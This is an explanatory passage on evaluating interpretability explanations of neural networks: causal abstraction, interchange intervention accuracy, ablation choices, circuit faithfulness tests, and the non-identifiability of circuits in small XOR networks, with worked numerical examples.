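Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the network's performance unchanged. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction also covers swaps that should change the answer in a particular way. It treats both the network and a simpler algorithm as causal models, in which each variable depends on earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a group of variables in the network, and changing either has the same effect.

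The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm for brackets outputs "balanced" only if both the count check and the depth check pass. The base input `())(` passes only the count check, while the source input `(())` passes both. If we run the algorithm on the base but set its depth check to the result for the source, it outputs "balanced". We then run the network on the base, replace the depth head's output with its output for the source, and see whether the network also outputs "balanced" even though the base string is unbalanced.

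Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm and the network agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b) = N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\,\Big].$$

Here P is a set of pairs, each made up of a base b and a source s, H is the algorithm, and N is the network. X is a variable of the algorithm, Z is the corresponding part of the network, and X(s) and Z(s) are their values for the source. The bracketed term is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network.

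For the program that records the loop's totals but calculates its answer from n, causal scrubbing can accept a wrong explanation that an interchange intervention would reject. Suppose the explanation lists both n and the totals as causes of the answer. Causal scrubbing swaps totals only between runs with the same totals, so the answer stays the same and the explanation passes. An interchange intervention replaces the totals for n = 5 with those for n = 6, which should change the answer if the explanation is right. The answer doesn't change, because the program never uses the totals.

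Causal scrubbing is stricter about what the explanation leaves out, because it replaces all of it at once, whereas a single interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network as it was for the base input. Geiger and colleagues describe these two methods, ablation, and several others in the same mathematical terms, so researchers can combine them.

Accuracy can also be high because many of the swaps shouldn't change the answer. Suppose the count and depth checks are independent and each passes half the time. Swapping the depth check changes the algorithm's answer only if the base passes the count check and the two strings have different depth results, which happens for a quarter of the pairs. A network that classified every string correctly, but whose output never changed after a swap, would score 75%. Researchers should therefore also report the accuracy for swaps that should change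 the answer.

A low accuracy may only mean that researchers looked in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that people who test the wrong pairing can miss a causal structure that the network really has. Distributed alignment search reduces this problem by learning the pairing. It trains an invertible map 𝒜 that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these and transforms the result back:

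$$\hat h = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\big((I-D)\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{source}})\big),$$

where D selects the coordinates to swap and I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose a network stores a variable in the sum of two units. If the base activations are (3, 1) and the source activations are (5, 1), the sums are 4 and 6 and the differences are 2 and 4. Taking the sum from the source and the difference from the base gives a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, which means activations of (4, 2). Swapping only the first unit would have changed the difference too, and swapping only the second would have changed nothing. The map has to be simple, since a flexible enough one can make almost any algorithm seem to fit.

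### Activations that an ordinary run never produces

The network in this example might never produce the point (4, 2) by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common. Suppose two units always produce points within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first unit from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that repeatedly swapping single units will eventually produce a point outside the normal region, unless that region is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

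This can make an explanation look right when it isn't. For example, a later unit might compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5), where h₁ and h₂ are the two activations. Inside the circle, their sum is never more than 1.41, so this unit is inactive in every ordinary run. At (1, 1), its activation is 0.5. If the unit promotes the answer that the explanation predicts, the intervention succeeds through a pathway that the network never ordinarily uses. An intervention can also activate a pathway that doesn't affect the answer on the tested inputs but would on others.

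Other changes are harmless, for instance if they lie in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't alter the final answer may still matter to someone who wants to explain an intermediate layer.

They measured activations after three common types of intervention, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three moved the activations outside their normal distribution. This doesn't prove the earlier conclusions wrong. As a partial remedy, they added a training penalty that keeps the swapped activations close to normal ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty reduced the displacement without making the interventions less accurate. On small artificial tasks, a version of it improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

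Grant and colleagues also ask researchers to report how far their interventions move the activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) does this and gives a good reason for one such move. Its researchers wanted to know what a network would do if the effects of two changes added up, so they replaced each activation with that sum. The question therefore required an unusual activation. When they pushed the activations further, they interpreted only the order of the effects, not their size.

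Causal scrubbing uses only activations from real inputs, but it can still combine them in unnatural ways. Testing the combined explanation of the bracket classifier mixes activations from as many as 51 strings in a single run. If the score drops, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may be reacting to a mixture it has never had to process.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Many explanations name only the components and connections that matter, without describing what each one computes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three common expectations about such circuits into statistical tests:

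- equivalence: on random inputs from the task, the circuit performs as well as the whole model, within a set tolerance;
- independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the original model's performance;
- minimality: every connection in the circuit is necessary.

The minimality test needs a standard for an unnecessary connection. To set one, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new connections and measured how much the performance changed. They repeated this up to 10,000 times to find the typical range of changes for connections that presumably don't matter. A connection in the original circuit fails the test if removing it changes performance no more than removing one of these typically does.

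They tested six published circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that a program had compiled from written instructions, so the right circuit was known. The other four were for repeating earlier text (induction), naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation, and the two tasks, one with names and one with years, that DistilGPT-2 had learned from GPT-2 with very different success.

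| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a list | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: share of x's so far | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Names, GPT-2 | fail | fail | fail |
| Years, GPT-2 | fail | fail | fail |

The results for the compiled circuits suggest that the tests work. None of the four circuits from trained networks passed all three. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no difference. A test with too little data would pass almost anything, and the researchers didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

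The circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The names and years circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, presumably because random circuits usually lack something essential. A comparison with random circuits of the same size is much easier to pass, and each of the 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues found beat 100 random sets of connections. Such a result shows that a circuit contains something relevant to the task, but this is far from enough to establish an explanation.

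The years circuit stayed faithful after the researchers removed about half its connections, and the names circuit stayed faithful after they removed about 20%, so several different circuits can pass the same test. As they removed more connections from the names circuit, its faithfulness went up and down instead of falling steadily, because some of its heads work against the right answer.

For names and years, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit when the researchers replaced activations with those from other prompts. This result makes no sense as a measure of importance, and it did not occur when they set the activations to zero instead.

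### How the choice of ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. Researchers can ablate components or only the connections between them, at every word or only at certain words. They can replace the original activations with zeros, averages, noise or activations from another prompt.

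For the names task, researchers usually measure the gap between the scores for the right name and the wrong one. The circuit's discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2's gap when they replaced all other components with averages. With other methods, Miller and colleagues got results above 100% and below 0%. The typical result was well over 100% when they removed connections at specific words instead of removing components, which is the method that best matches what the discoverers had proposed.

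The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 for one prompt and 1 for another, and the circuit's lead is 2 for both. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Neither average shows that the circuit halves one lead and doubles the other. In the real data, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

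Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task being explained. One of the compiled transformers calculates the share of x's so far, and one of its connections carries only the position of each symbol. These positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input. It seems essential when the activation is set to zero, because that removes the position information. Both results are correct, but for different questions about the model. Similarly, setting activations to zero suits a study of how GPT-2 comes to output a name at all, while replacing them with averages suits a study of how it selects one of two names.

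This is a good argument for stating the method precisely, but some choices are still better than others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, since nothing makes it neutral for the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends replacing activations with their averages. It reports that even part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy, and it acknowledges that its circuits are not maximally faithful. Averages over ordinary text also have an advantage over swaps between two matched prompts. If both prompts need the same information, a swap leaves it in place, so researchers overlook the component that carries it.

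Some findings hold for every type of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2, the heads that take over when others fail. It scored how well each method separated backup heads from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disabling one head at a time gave scores from 0.60, when zeros replaced the head's activations, to 0.75, when averages did. Measuring a head's importance while other heads were also disabled gave scores of 0.94 to 0.97 with zeros, averages, swaps and random noise. Repeating a test with several ablations is therefore an easy way to find out whether a result depends on one of them.

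### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

A circuit that reproduces a model's average performance may not reproduce its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked this for the names circuit by counting how often the circuit picked the same name as GPT-2. The recovered lead in the table is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. "Fitted constants" are fixed values chosen to keep the output close to the original's.

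| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Recovered lead | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Activations from other prompts | 0.64 | about 91% | 40.6% |
| Fitted constants | 0.91 | about 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two names to choose from, so flipping a coin would reproduce half of GPT-2's mistakes. With averages, the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of them because it usually gave the right answer. Missing the rest hardly affects its overall score because GPT-2 is seldom wrong. In one test set, GPT-2 made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts, so a program that always picked the right name would have agreed with it 99.1% of the time.

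Automatic search methods had the same problem, even when the goal was to match GPT-2's whole output distribution. In one search, giving mistakes half the total weight raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

The gap could exist partly because models make mistakes mostly on close decisions, which any small change can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers for which the model's preference was equally strong. This removed the gap in one circuit for Llama 3.1 8B on difficult science questions. Agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for wrong ones. A gap remained for all the circuits they tested on the names task.

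They searched for attention heads at particular positions in the prompt that would restore GPT-2's wrong answers without losing the right ones, and added 63 of them to the names circuit. On the 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with GPT-2 rose from 14.2% to 75.1% where GPT-2 was wrong, and fell by only 0.41 percentage points where it was right. Random additions of similar size did less well.

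In one case, the added heads changed which name the circuit's copying heads looked for, and the circuit's answer changed from "Sara" to "Courtney", which is GPT-2's answer. The original circuit left these heads out because they contribute little to getting the right answer, but an explanation of why GPT-2 fails on this prompt has to include them. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing mistakes as a necessary but not sufficient test.

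## An XOR network with many circuits that pass the same tests

More than one circuit passed the same test on GPT-2's years task, so the test couldn't establish which explanation was right. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every alternative. Nobody can check every alternative in a large model, so researchers have turned to networks that compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Such networks can be small enough for a computer to list and test every circuit. Many circuits passed, and in one network, further tests with unusual inputs, interventions and swapped activations still couldn't distinguish between some of them.

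### Two explanations with no unit in common

Suppose an XOR network with inputs a and b has four hidden units:

$$A=\text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad B=\text{ReLU}(b-a),\quad C=\text{ReLU}(a+b),\quad D=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

It answers "yes" if A + B + C − 2D is above 0.5.

| Input | A | B | C | D | A + B | C − 2D | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (yes) |
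| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (yes) |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |

We can keep any subset of the units and set the rest to zero, which gives 16 possible circuits. Six of them answer all four inputs correctly: the whole network, the three circuits that leave out only A, only B or only C, the pair A and B, and the pair C and D.

The two pairs share no units and suggest different explanations. A and B suggest that the network checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is, while C and D suggest that it checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Even under the second explanation, C could mean "at least one input is 1" or the number of 1s. Both readings fit every combination of values, because the isolated pair's output is yes whenever C is above zero and D is zero.

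Méloux's group looked for this kind of ambiguity in 2025. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR and listed every candidate explanation. In one strategy, they found a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then worked out what its units compute. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matches it.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer at either step. Several circuits reproduced the same outputs, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. Requiring zero error did not narrow the candidates to one, and neither did mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about a logical variable, or causal alignment, which uses interchange interventions. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing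 Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, describes the source of such a network's behaviour as non-identifiable.

### Testing the circuits on unusual inputs

A 2026 series of blog posts, *Which Circuit is it?*, tries to choose among circuits that pass the same tests. The experimenters trained an XOR network with two small hidden layers and tested every subcircuit. Several gave the correct output on all four inputs, and many of these didn't contain one another. For a given set of neurons, several choices of connections also worked. Preferring the circuit with the fewest connections didn't narrow the choice to one, because different circuits had the same number.

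The experimenters then added noise to the inputs, and also multiplied them, so that (0, 1) became (0, 10). Subcircuits 34 and 44 did best, but neither was clearly better than the other. With noise, subcircuit 34 matched the full network's answer more often than 44 did, but its raw output for the input 00 seemed to follow the network's less closely.

In a new network trained almost without noise, the tests gave conflicting results. Circuit 44 coped better with noise than circuit 47, but circuit 47 did better on inputs far from the usual four. The four-unit network shows how this can happen. At (0.5, 0.5), the whole network's total is 1, so it answers yes. C and D together also give 1, but A and B give 0, which is a no. At (0, 10), the whole network's total is 2 and A and B give 10, so both answer yes, but C and D give −8, which is a no. Each pair matches the network's answer on only one of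 these inputs, so which pair looks more faithful depends on the input tested.

The first network had trained on inputs with a fair amount of random noise, so it learned how to treat points near the usual four. Training without noise constrained the network only at those four points, and its answers elsewhere depended on chance details of training. The experimenters suggest that tests on unusual inputs are reliable only if the full network has learned the intended rule there, though they stress that their evidence comes from toy networks. This is a reason to distrust the ranking of the circuits, but a faithful circuit should still reproduce the network's mistakes.

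### What interventions added

The third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changes activations in the first network. For neurons inside a subcircuit, it makes the same change in the subcircuit and the full network and compares how their outputs shift. Changing neurons outside the subcircuit should have little effect on the full network's output.

| Neurons changed | Normal values | Extreme values |
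|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 slightly more faithful than 44 | most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | both pass | all subcircuits fail |

The tests with extreme values are hard to interpret. Most subcircuits passed when the changes were inside them, probably because the neurons use a function that levels off for large values. The experimenters take the failures in the other test, where the changes were outside the subcircuit, as a sign that the neurons there still influence the behaviour. Those neurons do have an influence under such changes, but the network may never produce these values in an ordinary run. Circuit 34 did best overall, but not by enough to convince the experimenters.

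The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapped activations between runs on different inputs, either for the whole subcircuit or for everything outside it. Several subcircuits had perfect scores when their own activations were swapped, but only Circuit 34 had the highest scores when the activations outside it were swapped. Testing the parts an explanation leaves out therefore separated the candidates better than testing the parts it includes.

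Even then, the experimenters had chosen only a set of neurons. Circuit 34 has several versions that connect the same neurons differently, and the best versions had identical scores. Tests on activations may not be able to distinguish these versions, so the experimenters plan to compare weights next.

Interventions on the four-unit network give a clearer result. For the input 10, setting A to zero changes the output of the pair A and B to no, but the whole network still outputs yes because C is 1. If we set C to zero instead, the pair C and D outputs no, but the whole network still outputs yes because A is 1. Each pair, taken as the explanation of the network, therefore predicts the wrong output in one of these cases. The network computes XOR in two ways at once, so the full explanation has to include both.

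Interventions on the whole network also show that C represents the number of 1s in the input, rather than whether at least one input is 1. We couldn't distinguish these two readings in the isolated pair. For the input 01, setting D to 1 lowers the total from 2 to 0, and the answer becomes no. If we then raise C from 1 to 2, the total rises to 1 and the answer is yes again. "At least one input is 1" is true for both values of C, so it can't explain why the answer changes.

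### A map that does the computing

Choosing between explanations becomes harder still if researchers can also choose how to read the activations, as in distributed alignment search, which learns the map between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can match any network that meets five conditions:

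- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activations;
- at every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

A match here means that the network and the algorithm give the same answer after every interchange intervention with values from real inputs.

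We can see how the map can do this in an XOR network with only the units A and B, preceded by a layer that copies the two inputs. The network outputs yes if a and b differ by more than 0.5, and it never computes whether both are 1. We want to match it to an algorithm that does compute whether both inputs are 1, and outputs yes if at least one is 1 but not both.

Our map turns the copied inputs into two numbers, the result of the check and a label from 1 to 4 that identifies the input. An interchange intervention takes the result from the source and the label from the base. The inverse of the map then turns this combination back into activations for the copying layer. The table shows these activations.

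| Base | Check says "not both 1" | Answer | Check says "both 1" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | no | (0.1, 0.1) | no |
| 01 | (0, 1) | yes | (0.2, 0.2) | no |
| 10 | (1, 0) | yes | (0.3, 0.3) | no |
| 11 | (0.9, 0.1) | yes | (1, 1) | no |

The network's answer now agrees with the algorithm's for all 16 pairs of base and source, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But the map computed the check and set the activations that produce the right answer. The four activation points with fractional values never occur in an ordinary run. With four different points, the same layer would match an algorithm that first checks whether both inputs are 0. The same concern applies to a trained stitching layer, which could also do the computation itself.

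The general proof builds such a map layer by layer. The theorem's conditions are fairly mild for language models, which almost never give two prompts the same activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues also proved. Sutter and colleagues accept that some outputs may be unreachable in theory, though this seems rare in practice. Small networks can more easily fail to meet the conditions. For example, the layer with only A and B gives 00 and 11 the same activations, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

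### Untrained language models that seem to know the answer

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights and the familiar task of choosing the right name. The algorithm first identifies which of the two people is giving, then outputs the other person's name.

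With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. Since the untrained models couldn't do the task, the map must have supplied much of the computation.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Accuracy with the most flexible map was nearly perfect before and after that point, so it could not be used to tell when the model learned. Accuracy with linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

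Another experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and checks whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm's intermediate steps were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, which also let a network with random weights reach over 80%. The conclusion about where the network stores these steps therefore depends on the type of map used.

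Flexible maps didn't always succeed. One algorithm tested on the same network starts by copying the whole first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too limited, since the network seems to keep that information.

The choice between maps has been called the non-linear representation dilemma. Simple maps may miss variables that a network stores in a complicated way, while very flexible ones can find variables that it doesn't use. Researchers had much the same debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. They never agreed on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

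### Allowing only simple maps

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, partly because a layer starts by forming weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use a variable that a weighted sum can recover. A linear map also has much less capacity than a nonlinear one to do the computing in place of the network.

This reply works for the XOR network that copies its inputs. The network's answer depends on the difference between a and b, which is zero for both 00 and 11. Under the false algorithm, the answer must stay "no" when 00 is the base and 11 the source, and change to "yes" when 11 is the base and 00 the source. With any linear map, these two swaps change the difference by equal and opposite amounts, so if one change is too small to affect the answer, the other is too. Therefore, no linear map can pass both tests.

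*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of maps as part of the claim, so a network implements an algorithm relative to the maps we allow. This responds to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if we can pair physical states with computational states however we like, the claim that an object performs a particular computation becomes trivial. For the task with two pairs of objects, no fixed groups of neurons matched the algorithm's steps, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal them.

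Searching with linear maps still assumes that a network stores its variables linearly. Some small recurrent networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody in 2025 knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

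Simple maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" and has an extra neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. The model writes "is" when its activation along some direction is below zero and "are" when it is above. The gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but the activation along this direction is −0.5 for both, so the model writes "is" in both cases.

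We can now rotate these two numbers by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate combines them equally. If we copy this coordinate from the run on "the woman" into the run on "the man", the activations change from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The rotation has carried information from a neuron that the model never uses to a direction that it does use, so the subject's gender seems to control the verb.

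Experiments with real language models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such "parasite features" in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. In reply to earlier work on a similar illusion, Wu's group argued that using directions the model normally ignores doesn't necessarily make an intervention wrong. That may be fair when both directions concern the same concept, but in this example one concerns gender and the other number, and the conclusion that gender controls the verb is false. Setting the gender neuron to zero in ordinary runs would expose the mistake, because the model's answers wouldn't change.

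### Testing on new swaps

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on combinations it hasn't seen. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports low accuracy in the names task when none of the test names were used to fit the map. This is a strong reason to distrust the untrained models' perfect scores.

But the new tests must depend on table entries that the swaps used for fitting did not supply. In the copying network, using 00, 01 or 10 as the source for the base 11 always leads to the same entry in the map's table, (0.9, 0.1). If we leave out only one of these swaps when fitting the map, the other two still supply that entry, and the map passes the test on the missing swap. If we leave out all three, the map lacks the entry it needs. A map that swaps the first input needs no such entries, and the network then correctly compares the source's first input with the base's second.

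Testing on new examples won't catch every false explanation. The rotation that links gender to the verb follows a consistent rule, so it would also work on new sentences with similar activations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further precautions: matching each variable to a separate part of the system, testing for influences that the explanation assumes are absent, and changing several variables at once. These reduce but don't eliminate the risk that a contrived map will pass.

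In the four-unit XOR network, changing several units at once reveals a dependence that changing one at a time misses. For the input 10, setting only A or only C to zero leaves the answer at yes, so each looks unnecessary. Setting both to zero changes the answer to no.

### Choosing the simplest explanation or keeping several

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which pair of units explains the four-unit network, since both pairs have two units and six connections. A and B are slightly simpler if we also count the constant that D subtracts, but the network relies on C and D just as much. Simplicity is a better reason to reject the map for the copying network, because the map needs a table of special cases and the claim that the network compares a with b does not.

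*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends simplicity on different grounds. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm except on one input, which it gets wrong. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, but the simpler one may be more useful for prediction, and it lets us describe the exception as a mistake. Anyone who wants to know when the network fails still needs to know the exception.

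We could also keep several explanations. Méloux's group suggest that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, though having several is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the network. Some differences between circuits are unimportant, as Makou and colleagues found for common and rare word fragments.

For the four-unit network, knowing either pair is enough to predict the outputs for the usual four inputs, but controlling the network requires knowing more. Someone who trusted the first explanation might disable A and B to stop the network from computing XOR, but it would still give the correct output for all four inputs.
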